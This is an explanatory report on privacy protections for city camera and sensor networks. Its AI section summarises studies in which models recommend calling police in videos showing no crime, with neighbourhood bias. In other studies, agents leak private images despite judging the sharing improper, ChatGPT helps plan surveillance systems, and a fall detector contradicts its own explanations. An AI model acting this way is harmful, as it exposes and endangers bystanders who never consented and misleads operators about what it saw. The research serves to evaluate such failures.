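The phone also has to determine which requests apply to its owner, so that a cyclist's phone doesn't respond to a request about pedestrians. The researchers' software identified walking, cycling and driving from motion-sensor data with 99.7% accuracy. Matching a phone to one walker among the boxes that a node broadcasts was harder. The software compared the rhythm of the phone's movement with that of each box and scored 0.72, where 1 means no missed or wrong matches.

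If phones sometimes record a change of trains as an exit, they report trips that never ended at that station. With an exit-detection score of 0.9 and the worst station layout, these mistakes raised the error in the weekly figures to 0.49, far more than the noise adds. A city would therefore gain more from better detection than from a larger privacy budget.

### What a given epsilon covers

An operator could truthfully advertise "ε = 1" for systems that protect people very differently, because the formula compares data with and without some unit of information, and each system's designers choose that unit.

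| System | What ε covers |
|---|---|
| *Privid* | Anything a camera sees for no longer than a set time, no more than a set number of times |
| *CityOS*, counts at one place | One person at one node during a few minutes |
| *CityOS*, citywide statistics | Everything one phone reports in a period such as a week |
| Rezaei's traffic descriptions | One event that touches a limited number of video chunks |

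Rezaei states that protecting an event is not the same as protecting a person, who may stay longer, return or pass other cameras. In that design, a limit of two chunks of two seconds each guarantees full protection only to events of up to two seconds. Crossing a road usually takes longer, and a longer event can span three chunks.

Buyers may struggle to see through such claims. NIST, the US standards agency, says that a lack of standards makes differential privacy harder to use well, and gives the example of a vendor who promises that its software makes re-identification impossible. NIST published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) to help organisations assess such promises. For a street system, a council should ask at least what counts as one person's data, how long the privacy budget lasts, whether it covers all the cameras together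 and whether the sensitivity was proved or measured.

### Who must be trusted and who is left out

All of these guarantees assume that the node runs the intended software. The node receives the raw video, and whoever controls it could install face recognition and keep publishing the same noisy counts without pedestrians noticing. *CityOS* recommends that different organisations run the nodes where possible, so that none of them can follow people across the city. If one organisation runs all the nodes, only a policy stops it from combining their data.

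Early deletion still limits the damage, because a hacker who briefly breaks into a node, or a new mayor with different views on privacy, will find a few days of data at most. But it can also harm the people being observed. A driver who needs footage of a collision for an insurance claim may find that the node has already deleted it.

The designers' threat model, the list of attacks they tried to withstand, does not include broad government surveillance. They do not claim to stop anyone who can tap many nodes or legally compel access to them. This limit is reasonable for an engineering project, but it excludes some of the operators that people have most reason to worry about. If the police run the nodes, the design can stop a parking app from tracking people, but it can't stop the police from doing so.

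A system that releases only statistics also cannot find a particular person, so it could not have been used to search for the missing girl in South Wales. *Privid* says that such searches are "directly at odds with individual privacy" and leaves them out. A city that wants both statistics and searches would need a separate search system with its own rules, and the noise in the traffic counts would not limit that system.

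Cameras at a junction still count people without phones, but those people never receive the broadcasts and do not appear in citywide statistics. They probably include many young children, some older people and those who cannot afford a smartphone. If a city uses the statistics to plan bus routes, it may fail to count the people who depend most on buses.

Finally, differential privacy hides individuals but not groups. Suppose 300 people leave a mosque after Friday prayers, and the node outside publishes a count whose noise has a standard deviation of 12.7. Nobody can tell from the count whether a particular man was there, but anyone can see that the mosque is well attended and when it empties. Harrison and Leeman state the general rule that ε becomes k times as large for k people together, so with 300 people the guarantee no longer protects them as a group.

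A count of people at the door of a place of worship must reveal crowds to be useful to a traffic planner. But the same accurate figure could help police decide where to send extra patrols, or help a landlord decide which streets to avoid. Adding enough noise to protect the worshippers would make the count useless to everyone. A better protection is a rule against counting people at that door, or against using the count for anything except traffic.

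## Computing on hidden data and proving which software ran

A junction computer that publishes only noisy counts still handles the raw video, so pedestrians have to trust whoever controls it. Cryptographers have found ways to compute a result from readings that no single organisation can see, and chipmakers sell processors designed to deny their own operators access to the data inside. Other tools let an outsider check which software a computer is running. Most of this technology was designed for cloud computing, where a customer wants to hide data from the company that owns the servers. On a street, the people who need protection are not the customer, and some of these tools do much less for them.

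### Adding up counts that nobody sees

Secure multiparty computation lets several organisations calculate a result together without showing each other their data. A common method, secret sharing, splits each number into random pieces called shares. *CryptPEFT* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sets out the arithmetic.

Suppose the cameras count 12, 30 and 25 pedestrians, and the city needs only the total. The council, a university and a civil liberties group each run a server. All sums keep only their last two digits. The first camera picks two random numbers between 0 and 99, such as 47 and 81, and chooses a third, 84, so that the three add up to 212, which becomes its count of 12. It sends one number to each server and deletes the count. The other cameras do the same.

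| | Council | University | Civil liberties group | Sum, wrapping at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera 1 | 47 | 81 | 84 | 12 |
| Camera 2 | 15 | 62 | 53 | 30 |
| Camera 3 | 90 | 8 | 27 | 25 |
| Server's total | 52 | 51 | 64 | 67 |

Each server adds up its column and publishes only the total. Together, the three totals give the right answer, 67. The council has seen 47, 15 and 90, which are random numbers whatever the counts were. Even if the council and the university pooled their shares, they could not work out any one camera's count. A real system would wrap at a much larger number that the total would never reach.

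Multiplying hidden numbers takes more work, because the servers have to exchange messages. They start with shares of two random numbers, a and b, and of their product, c. To multiply x by y, they jointly reveal x − a and y − b. These differences give nothing away, since nobody knows a or b. Each server can then calculate its share of the product from:

xy = c + (x − a)b + (y − b)a + (x − a)(y − b)

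A neural network needs millions of multiplications and also comparisons, which are slower still. *Federated Inference* (2026) timed a small neural network at 0.4 milliseconds normally and 75 milliseconds under this kind of protocol, excluding network delay. In *SecONNds*, Balla (2025) combined secret sharing with encryption to run SqueezeNet, a compact image classifier. Each image took 2.8 seconds and 420 mebibytes of communication. A camera sending one frame a second would generate about 38 terabytes of traffic a day.

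Xia and colleagues ran a larger image model in 2.26 seconds by protecting only a small add-on and running the rest, a publicly available model, without protection. Whoever runs the public part sees the picture, so on a street the camera itself would have to run that part.

### Who holds the shares

Secret sharing fails if enough of the organisations combine their shares. *PRICE* (2026) notes that systems with three servers often assume the servers do not collude. The cameras' counts stay hidden unless all three organisations collude, but some faster protocols fail if any two do.

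Bloemen, Gillespie and colleagues designed one of these faster protocols for World, formerly Worldcoin, in *Large-Scale MPC* (2024). World scans people's irises so that nobody registers twice, and its scheme covers nearly 18 million people, according to Biometric Update's *Taceo Network enables private shared state for hosting sensitive parts of workflow*. The protocol can handle this many people because comparing two irises mostly means multiplying two lists of numbers and adding the products, which is also how software compares faces.

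World says its current system makes 50 million comparisons a second. If comparing faces took no longer than comparing irises, the system could check 5,000 passers-by a second against a watchlist of 10,000.

The servers were not always independent. In 2024 one of the organisations processing the shares was a subsidiary of the foundation behind World, and its contract set penalties for merging them. Biometric Update's *World, Trust Stamp each unveil biometric MPC partnerships* reports that an outside company and three universities now run the servers. A city that gave its shares to the council, the police and their shared IT contractor would have the same weakness as the 2024 arrangement, because the organisations holding them would not be independent.

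Splitting the data did not satisfy regulators either. The foundation argued that it could no longer recombine the shares and identify anyone, but the Bavarian Data Protection Authority (2025) ordered it to erase both the shares and the original iris codes once the decision became final. In February 2026 Spain's regulator, the AEPD (2026), warned that the newer system might still process biometric data, in which case it would need a legal basis and would have to be shown to be necessary and proportionate. The AEPD issued this warning as a precaution and did not find that World had broken the law.

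The result can also leak information. Secret sharing does not stop anyone from subtracting one exact total from another, so before publishing anything, the servers should still add the noise required for differential privacy.

### Arithmetic on encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption needs only one server. The three cameras encrypt 12, 30 and 25, and the server adds the encrypted numbers without being able to read them. The result is an encrypted 67, which only the holder of the private key can decrypt.

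Who can read the data therefore depends on who has the key. A hospital that rents computing power can keep the key and hide its records from the cloud company. If a police force does the same with street footage, the cloud company can't see the footage, but the police can still decrypt all of it. To protect pedestrians from the operator, an independent body would have to hold the key and agree to decrypt only totals.

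This method is also slow. Each multiplication uses up some of an encrypted number's capacity for further calculation, which the server has to restore with a procedure called bootstrapping. In *NPUFHE*, Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026) reduced bootstrapping to 0.95 seconds on an AI chip. Classifying one picture from CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 × 32 pixel images, took 9.87 seconds. A full-HD video frame has about 2,000 times as many pixels as one of these images.

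Processing images in batches helps somewhat. In *Towards Deep Encrypted Training* (2026), ResNet-34, a larger network, took between 25 and 103 seconds per image, and encryption lowered its accuracy from 76.5% to 74.4%. Comparing two faces entirely under encryption takes far longer, about 23 minutes per pair in a system cited by Ke and colleagues.

Computing on encrypted data is much faster if the camera does the most demanding processing before encryption. In *Lightweight, Practical Encrypted Face Recognition with GPU Support* (De Micheli, Hafiz and colleagues, 2026), the device in front of the person turns the face into an embedding and encrypts it, and a server then compares it with an encrypted database. The comparison took less than a second for about 32,000 faces on one graphics processor, and for about 524,000 on a cluster of up to eight. Searching for a face under encryption is therefore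 already fast enough to be useful, but it would still be difficult for a server to detect from encrypted video whether a bin is full.

### Processors that lock out their operator

In a trusted execution environment, the processor keeps a program's memory encrypted with keys that the rest of the machine does not have, and decrypts the data only inside the chip. The program runs at close to normal speed because it computes on decrypted data.

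Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that this protection slowed well-configured AI models by about 1–3%, and models on standard software by 30–40%. They work for a company in this business and did not test whether the protection is effective. In tests on older chips, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports delays about 21–30% longer, and Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *EnclaveX*, found that the amount of work completed fell by 35–63%.

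All three studies used language models. Video would add traffic between the main processor and the graphics processor, and that traffic has to be encrypted too. Asad and Grunseid measured that link at about 10 gigabytes a second, enough for uncompressed full-HD video from roughly 50 cameras, so the link need not be a bottleneck.

People have to trust the chipmaker, the software inside the protected area, and possibly the system administrators. Schambach and colleagues point out that in a common cloud set-up, an administrator can log in to the protected virtual machine and read what is there. They propose giving the decryption keys only to the approved application and blocking anyone from copying its memory.

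### Training without collecting the footage

Federated learning lets a vendor train a model without gathering everyone's footage on one server, as is usually done. Each camera or city trains a copy of the model on its own footage and sends back only the changes to the model's internal numbers. The vendor averages these changes, sends out the updated model and repeats the process.

Federated learning keeps the training footage where it was, although the changes to the model can sometimes reveal something about it. It does not limit who sees the footage of new people that the model analyses once it is in use, or who sees the results, and a face recogniser trained this way recognises passers-by as well as any other.

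### Checking the software from outside

An operator may say that its server only counts pedestrians. Remote attestation lets somebody else check which program is running:

1. The operator publishes the program. Anyone can inspect it and calculate its hash, a short code that changes if the program does.
2. When the server starts, its processor calculates the hash of the software it loads.
3. An outsider sends the server a random number. The processor returns a report containing the hash and that number, signed with a key that the chipmaker vouches for. The random number prevents the operator from reusing an old report.
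4. The outsider checks the signature and compares the two hashes.

The graphics processor needs a similar check. In the system Schambach and colleagues built, an application gets its decryption keys only after the main processor, the graphics processor and the application have all passed their checks.

A tamper-evident log makes it harder to swap the program later. Each entry records a software release together with the hash of the previous entry. If the operator rewrites an old entry, every later hash changes, and a journalist who wrote down last month's hash can prove the change. Checking the log does not reveal whether the operator recorded every release.

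Apple runs a large service of this kind, Private Cloud Compute, which it introduced in 2024 to handle AI requests too demanding for a phone. The phone sends data only to servers running software that Apple has approved. Apple publishes the software, and MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024) describes tools that let researchers run it on a Mac and check the log of releases. For its *SOC 3* (2026), Apple also commissioned Ernst & Young to examine its controls over the system that sets up the servers.

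In June 2026 Apple extended the service to Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the company keeps an append-only record of all the Google hardware involved. For the most sensitive components, technology from at least two independent vendors must verify the software. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over the summer.

These precautions matter because protected processors have known weaknesses. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes a cheap attack that requires physical access to the machine and defeats the latest protections from all three major chipmakers. The attacker can also steal the keys that sign attestation reports and then pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one. SC Media reports that Intel and AMD do not intend to fix the problem.

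Apple's customers can hope that guards keep attackers out of the data centre. But the operator of a street sensor network may own the building, the server and the box on the pole, so the organisation that pedestrians most need to restrain has the physical access that the attack requires. Keeping the server on someone else's premises would be safer.

Attestation also depends on data being withheld when the check fails. An iPhone does this for its owner. A pedestrian can't withhold her data, because the operator's camera takes her picture whatever she does. Her protection depends on a regulator or another outsider who checks the attestation reports and has the power to switch the system off.

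### Proving the calculation

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a computer did a calculation correctly without revealing the data it used. It relies on mathematics instead of a chipmaker's keys. The operator first publishes a commitment to its model, a short code that it cannot later match to a different model. After the model analyses a frame, the operator translates the calculation into equations and produces a proof that they hold.

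The checker verifies the calculation without repeating all of it. In many of these systems, the operator encodes the calculation as polynomials, and the checker tests them at random points. Two different polynomials of degree 10 can agree at no more than ten points, so if the checker picks one of a trillion points at random, a false claim has at most a ten-in-a-trillion chance of passing.

Proofs are quick to check but slow to produce. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) sped up production by splitting a model into sections and proving them in parallel. On a machine with 192 processor cores, this cut proving time from 67 to 20.6 seconds for VGG-16, an image classifier, and from 147.7 to 30.6 seconds for GPT-2, a small language model. Proving GPT-2 still took over 300 times as long as running it.

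The Llama 2 figure in the table comes from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026). The faster VGG-16 time and the remaining rows come from a survey, *Toward Web 4.0* (2026). The hardware differs, so the times are only roughly comparable.

| Model | Parameters | Time to produce a proof |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 (images) | 15 million | 2.2 or 20.6 seconds per image |
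| GPT-2 (text) | 124 million | 30.6 seconds for 64 tokens (word pieces) |
| Llama 2 (text) | 7 billion | 388 seconds per run |
| Llama 3 (text) | 8 billion | 150 seconds per token |
| Unnamed language model | 13 billion | Under 15 minutes for 2,048 tokens |

*Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a method meant to work even for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. But *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the four vendors it studied sold such proofs, and it rated the proofs as still needing research and development. Proving a yes-or-no answer about one frame would probably take minutes for a vision-language model the size of Llama 3.

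*Towards Verifiable AI* offers a much lighter method, which commits to the calculation in 5.8 milliseconds. It is lighter because it shows the checker some of the model's actual numbers, which reduces secrecy.

An auditor could also ask for proofs of only some frames. Suppose the operator commits to a day's frames and results, 86,400 of each at one per second, and the auditor then picks 100 at random. With VGG-16, proving those 100 would take between 4 and 35 minutes. If the operator had used a different model on 5% of the day's frames, the auditor would catch it more than 99% of the time. But if the operator had used a different model on only ten frames, to look for one person, the auditor's chance of catching it would be about 1%.

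### What a valid proof leaves open

All these checks cover only what happens after data reaches the computer, so they cannot show that the data is genuine or complete. An operator could feed yesterday's footage into an attested counter, or unplug the camera while officers make an arrest. A camera that signed and numbered every frame would make gaps visible, but someone could still turn it to face a wall.

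They also cannot rule out a second copy of the camera feed. An operator could split the cable from the camera, sending one feed to the attested counter and the other to a face recogniser. The counter would still pass every check. Finding the recogniser requires people who can inspect the building, the wiring and the contracts.

Finally, hiding the data does not make the purpose acceptable. A face search run under encryption can keep everyone else's face from the server, which benefits the crowd, but it still finds the man on the watchlist, and the police still stop him. If he is on the list because he organised a march, encryption could make matters worse by hiding from auditors whom the police were looking for.

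Encryption could instead help enforce a condition on the search. If a court held part of the key needed to decrypt a match, the police could not read the match without the court's agreement. The warrant rule for the crossing camera would then depend on a judge being willing to refuse the police, rather than on the operator labelling its own data honestly.

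## How AI models treat the people in a feed

Attestation can prove that an operator is running a particular model, but not how the model will treat the people it sees. An operator can now send frames to a general-purpose model such as Claude, Gemini or GPT-5 with an instruction like "tell the control room about anything suspicious". The model then decides what counts as suspicious. If the operator has connected it to other software, it may also send the alert, search old footage or write the report.

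The developer can train the model to refuse some requests or withhold some information, often using written principles for how it should behave. The developer can also publish a usage policy that tells customers what they may not do with the model. Either the developer or the operator can add filters, which are separate programs that block certain inputs or outputs. A contract can set further limits for a particular customer. Training and filters affect every request, while policies and contracts work only if somebody notices a breach and acts on it.

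### Deciding when to call the police

*As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"* (Jain, Calacci and Wilson, 2024) was an early test of how models judge strangers. It used 928 short videos from Amazon's Ring doorbell cameras, which residents of three American metropolitan areas had posted on Ring's neighbourhood app in 2019. Each video showed one person near a home, and hired annotators labelled 39% of the videos as showing a theft or break-in. The researchers gave three models up to ten still frames from each video and asked whether a crime was happening and, separately, whether the police should be called. They asked each model each question three times per video, so each row of the table totals 2,784 answers.

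| Model and question | Yes | No | Unclear | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: crime? | 10 | 1,992 | 0 | 782 |
| GPT-4: police? | 109 | 429 | 0 | 2,246 |
| Gemini 1.0: crime? | 0 | 266 | 2,518 | 0 |
| Gemini 1.0: police? | 1,284 | 1,131 | 369 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet: crime? | 337 | 1,605 | 842 | 0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet: police? | 1,237 | 317 | 1,230 | 0 |

Gemini never answered that a crime was happening but advised calling the police 1,284 times. These results are largely compatible, because Gemini's answers about crime were usually unclear and people can sensibly call the police without being sure. More worryingly, Gemini advised calling the police for 38.5% of the videos in which annotators saw no crime, and Claude did so for 43.0%. GPT-4 did so for 11.9% of those it answered. In neighbourhoods without a white majority, Claude advised calling the police for 45.4% of the videos with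 a crime and 45.1% of those without, so its advice there was useless for telling whether a crime was happening.

The rates might be lower on ordinary doorbell footage, because residents chose to post these videos on an app mostly about crime and safety, and the prompt described "an unfamiliar person near someone's home".

Jain and colleagues found no sign that the models recommended the police more often for people with darker skin. The neighbourhood did matter, although nobody had told the models where the videos came from. After allowing for what the person was doing, the time of day and other factors, GPT-4 was about 3 percentage points less likely to recommend the police in a neighbourhood with 10 percentage points more white residents, and Gemini was 1.6 points less likely. But when a crime was under way, Gemini recommended the police more often in majority-white neighbourhoods (64.7%)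 than elsewhere (51.8%). The bias could therefore lead to unneeded police visits or leave a victim without help. The researchers could not tell which details in the pictures the models were responding to.

These models are long out of date, and nobody appears to have published a repeat with newer ones. *FairLens* (2026), a set of fairness tests, includes questions that a repeat could use, such as whether the person in a picture looks like a threat.

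### Newer models as witnesses

A model that writes the record of an encounter can harm someone without recommending anything. *From Weapons to Events* (Mustafa and Husain, 2026) tested three 2026 models, and a combined system that used GPT-5, on 27 recordings from British police body cameras. The combined system did best overall, but 13.6% of the events it reported were unsupported by the footage. It also attributed 27.7% of utterances to the wrong kind of speaker, an error that could attribute an officer's threat to the man under arrest. The recordings total only 118 minutes and mostly come from news coverage of serious incidents, so routine encounters might give different results.

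Models can also err by doing too little, such as missing a fall and leaving someone lying on the floor. *Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell* (2026) describes sending clips from a thermal camera in an occupied home to Gemini 3.8 Flash. The model raised no false alarms in 395 clips from 76 hours of ordinary life, but it caught only four of nine staged falls in plain view and none of the 15 partly hidden by furniture or something else. It dismissed 17 of the 20 falls it missed as out of view, although its own explanations for 16 of those 17 described a person losing balance or collapsing. As with the doorbell videos, the verdict did not follow from the description.

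Microphones may be a bigger source of bias than cameras. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (Elobaid, 2026) tested four models that accept sound as well as pictures. Their accuracy differed fairly little between groups on images and video, but on audio it varied widely with people's age, gender and language.

### Knowing a norm and following it

A model may recognise that sharing something would be wrong and share it anyway. *MPCI-Bench* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) tests for this with 1,026 pairs of cases. Both cases in a pair use the same picture, but sharing it is proper in one and improper in the other, judged by the five parameters of contextual integrity. In the paper's illustration, a photographer has a picture of someone in traditional dress at a festival. Sending it to a cultural archive documents a public event, while sending it to an employer who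 is vetting that person risks discrimination.

Researchers first asked each model whether sharing would be appropriate. Then they placed the model in a simulated office with email and messaging tools, told it to complete the task and checked what it sent.

| Model | Judged correctly whether to share | Leaked the image when sharing was improper | Shared the image when sharing was proper |
|---|---|---|---|
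| GPT-4o | 88.5% | 90.4% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5 | 89.7% | 56.9% | 92.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 90.4% | 91.6% | 97.4% |

The three models were about equally good at judging, but GPT-5 leaked far fewer images. A city that tested the models only by asking them questions about privacy would have learned almost nothing about this difference. In most of the leaks, the model simply attached the file. In a street sensor network, a model asked to tell a shopkeeper about a theft might attach a frame that also shows five other customers.

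Models leaked images more often than text. Wang and Zhang report that GPT-4o leaked private text in 43.7% of the improper cases and images in 90.4%, though their table gives 40.9% for text. Part of the gap probably comes from the design of the cases, in which the image always helped to complete the task, while the private text was something the sender had merely come across. GPT-4o also wrote the cases and scored the results, and people checked only a sample of 50 stories.

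Later models vary widely. In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) gave 15 models everyday text-based office requests, such as sending a colleague the office supplies from a shopping list that also contained personal items. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked something in 13.7% of the scenarios and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 98.3%, while the average was 67.9%. Gemini more often included everything it was supposed to send, in 96.6% of scenarios against Claude's 81.2%, so a buyer who looked only at whether the task was completed would have preferred it. An automated search had picked scenarios likely to cause leaks, so the ranking is more informative than the percentages.

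A city's system would usually have many users, including transport planners, police officers and contractors. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand et al., 2026) tested shared systems of this kind. Better system design helped, but even leading models could not reliably keep information from users who had no right to it. Giving the planners' model no access to the police footage would be safer than relying on it to withhold the footage.

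### Correcting the model

The easiest remedy is to give the model a better instruction. Wang and Zhang tested several instructions on two models. Telling a model to check a data flow against privacy norms before acting cut image leaks from 82.1% to 29.6% for Mistral Large 3 and from 80.0% to 13.1% for Qwen3-VL-8B. Both still shared at least 90% of the images they were meant to share. Telling Mistral to reason step by step cut its leaks further, to 8.6%, but only because it stopped sharing almost all images, and it sent just 13.4% of those it was meant to share. The same instruction barely changed Qwen's behaviour, so an operator would have to test any wording on its own model. The operator could also delete the instruction at any time.

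*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes training a language model by rewarding it for reasoning about context and disclosing only what is appropriate. About 700 artificial examples were enough to reduce improper disclosure substantially without making the model less useful, but the tasks involved only text.

A third method, steering, changes the model's internal numbers while it answers. *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to questions about where a photograph was taken. A precise answer is fine for a famous landmark but may expose someone photographed at home. The paper uses three levels of detail: A for answers that don't identify even the country, B for a country or city, and C for the exact place.

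Before a model writes its first word, it turns the picture and question into a long list of numbers called its hidden state. A simple formula applied to those numbers predicted the proper level more accurately than the model's own answer did. For Qwen3.5-4B, the formula was right 57.6% of the time and the answer 47.3%. The hidden state evidently contained information about what was appropriate that the model did not use in its answer.

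The steering method has two steps. A router first predicts the proper level from the hidden state. If the level is A, the software then adjusts the hidden state h as the model writes:

h′ = h + α(μ_A − μ_B)

Here μ_A and μ_B are the average hidden states during past answers at levels A and B, and α sets the strength of the push. For level C, the software instead adds a multiple of μ_C − μ_B, which makes the answer more precise. The software makes no change for level B.

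| Qwen3.5-4B | Right level of detail | Too much detail | Too little detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 47.3% | 43.6% | 9.1% |
| Steered | 58.5% | 30.7% | 10.8% |
| Retrained | 64.2% | 13.2% | 22.6% |

Retraining protected people better but made the model withhold more than necessary. With steering, the model still revealed too much in almost a third of cases. Chen and colleagues tested only small, openly available models, and the operator of such a model controls the adjustment. An operator that wanted everyone's exact location could push the model towards level C for every photograph.

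### Helping to build a surveillance system

Advice that a model gave before the cameras were switched on may also affect the people in a feed. For *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain and Vincent (2026) sent ChatGPT 55 plainly worded surveillance requests between March and May 2026, using the free public website without logging in. ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of them.

The model helped with six of seven requests about physical infrastructure, such as plans for a live face recognition system with 500 cameras or for sensors in street furniture to monitor pedestrians. It also helped with all four requests that combined several kinds of surveillance. It helped with only two of seven requests for automated systems that would monitor people with little human review. In one case it declined to help suppress political dissidents, then described how a government might combine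 cameras, phone records and social media to do so.

The 60% rate describes this set of prompts on one system. The researchers picked the prompts by hand and refined them through trial and error, and one person scored the answers. OpenAI does not disclose which version of the model the public site was using. Some of the prompts also have legitimate uses, since someone has to plan a station's cameras. Hussain and Vincent accept that much of the information is available elsewhere, but they worry that a chatbot gathers it in one place and adapts it to the user's situation, which would help a small police force or a stalker more than an experienced engineer. They did not compare ChatGPT with an ordinary web search, so the size of that advantage is unknown.

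### What developers forbid

The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. OpenAI's new *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | Banned for tracking people without their consent | Live biometric identification in public banned, as are face databases made without consent |
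| Following people | Banned without their consent, whether live or from stored data | Monitoring or profiling private information banned without authorisation |
| Police work | Suggesting whom to investigate or arrest banned | Allowed only with OpenAI's approval |
| Inferring emotions | Banned except for medical or safety reasons | Banned at work and in education, with the same exceptions |
| Government customers | Contracts may adapt the limits to the customer's mission and legal powers | Exceptions possible case by case |

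Both policies protect non-users by requiring their consent or authorisation. Makers of home cameras tend to leave this protection to the buyer. *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* (2025), a review of 20 brands, quotes Google Nest telling owners that they, not Nest, must comply with the law and may need to warn visitors.

Anthropic's standard rules on police use are stricter than OpenAI's. A police force would break them by asking Claude whether officers should investigate a man in a video, but it could ask OpenAI for permission to do the same with its models. A city that wanted only a pedestrian count could use Claude, because Anthropic allows aggregated analysis. OpenAI's ban on biometric identification covers "real-time" use, so a face search through last week's footage would fall under its other rules.

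The exemptions in the last row weaken all the other rows. OpenAI says customers may "never" use its services for live biometric identification in public, but the same policy allows it to exempt chosen partners from "certain restrictions" without listing which. A resident cannot tell from either policy what exemptions the local police have negotiated.

Enforcement depends on the developer noticing a violation. Anthropic monitors use, can suspend customers, and accepts reports of harmful outputs, but a pedestrian is unlikely to know which company's model is analyzing the feed. The policies also do not apply to an operator that runs an open model such as Qwen3-VL on its own servers. Qwen3-VL rarely refused the profiling questions in MultiPriv.

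### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute between Anthropic and the US military tested how far a supplier can limit a government's use of AI. In early 2026 Anthropic sought assurances that the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* reports that the department wanted to be able to use AI for "any lawful purpose". The talks collapsed, and according to The Intercept (2026), President Trump ordered the government to phase out Anthropic's tools within six months. The department also designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that it considers a danger to its systems.

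OpenAI then made its own deal. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* lists mass domestic surveillance among the uses it rules out. According to EFF, a digital rights group, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded after protests that the first version had been "opportunistic and sloppy". He announced an added clause that, consistent with applicable laws, bars deliberate use of the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". Townhall quotes him as saying that intelligence agencies such as the NSA could not use the service unless the contract was changed again.

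EFF doubts that a promise tied to existing law will prevent surveillance. Tech Policy Press infers from the Pentagon's position that the government considers some domestic mass surveillance legal. If so, obeying the law would not rule it out. In Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), an OpenAI insider argues that critics have focused too much on wording, and that it matters more whether both sides share an understanding of what the models will do and keep to it. He says this understanding also excludes analyzing commercially available data for mass surveillance. But outsiders have little chance of checking how the Pentagon uses a model on classified networks.

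The government has a reasonable case for refusing such terms. Voters can't remove the head of an AI company the way they can remove a president, and if every supplier wrote its own limits, the rules for surveillance would depend on which software an agency bought. The government has also argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models is a security risk. A commander does need to know that a supplier will not change or withdraw a system during an operation.

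A company that declines to sell its product for a particular purpose still leaves the government free to buy elsewhere. Its refusal can also draw attention to a practice that the law has not caught up with. Public oversight may be too slow to do this alone. OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* argues that small teams using paper-era methods can hardly review systems that work at machine speed, and it calls for more capacity for oversight bodies. Punishing a supplier for asking for limits goes further than rejecting its terms, and may discourage other companies from asking.

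A supplier's limits are better than none for the people being watched, but the company and the government department that signed the contract can change those limits. The people in the feed did not sign the contract and may never see it. OpenAI's added clause protects only "U.S. persons and nationals", so it does not cover most people who live outside the United States.

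## City projects built for services and safety

Residents can vote out a city council, so they should have more influence over a city's own sensors than over a contract between an AI company and a government department. But a council may not know what its sensors will eventually be used for. Aalborg, Toronto, San Diego and Trento all planned sensor projects to provide a service or make people safer, and only Aalborg's has kept roughly to its original purpose.

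### Aalborg's thermal cameras

The municipality of Aalborg, in northern Denmark, wanted cameras that could detect people falling into the fjord that runs through the city. The fjord has strong currents, and the old industrial harbour beside it is now a promenade close to the city's nightclubs. *Detecting and Preventing Drowning Accidents using Thermal Cameras* (2016), a master's thesis, reports that eight people had drowned there since 2008 and describes the first software developed to detect such falls. The software tracked people in images from three thermal cameras and checked whether anyone crossed a virtual line into the water.

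The software detected every fall in its tests and raised 0.08 false alarms an hour. With ten hours of darkness a night, that would be about 290 false alarms a year, compared with roughly one drowning. A control room could easily check one false alarm a night, although its staff might start to expect every alarm to be false. The software was much worse at predicting falls, giving advance warning of only 24% of the times someone crossed the line.

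Hikvision, a camera manufacturer, and Milestone Systems, which makes video software, supported the project. Security World Market's *Hikvision thermal cameras secure the waterfront in Aalborg, Denmark* describes a plan for the software to alert the emergency services when someone behaved dangerously near the water. A camera on a nearby bridge would start recording at the same time, and the control centre could watch live. The municipality maintains the cameras, and the regional emergency service, Nordjyllands Beredskab, operates them. TrygFonden, a Danish safety foundation, paid for further research at Aalborg University.

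The main safeguard is the use of thermal images. The fixed camera in that research can also record ordinary video, but Liu (2022) explains in *Automatic Analysis of People in Thermal Imagery* that, to protect pedestrians' privacy, the researchers used only the thermal channel. This protection therefore depends on a setting that someone could change.

The tests of the harbour detector described earlier used images from a single winter month. Liu also reports how two detectors trained on 100 images from the coldest day in February scored in other months. A perfect score is 1.

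| Detector | January | April | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.34 |

Training on images from all of February did not fix the problem, but adding 100 images from an unusual day in March improved the results. Most drownings in Danish harbours happen in the colder months, when the detectors work best. Still, a city that tested its system only in winter could badly overestimate how well it would work in summer.

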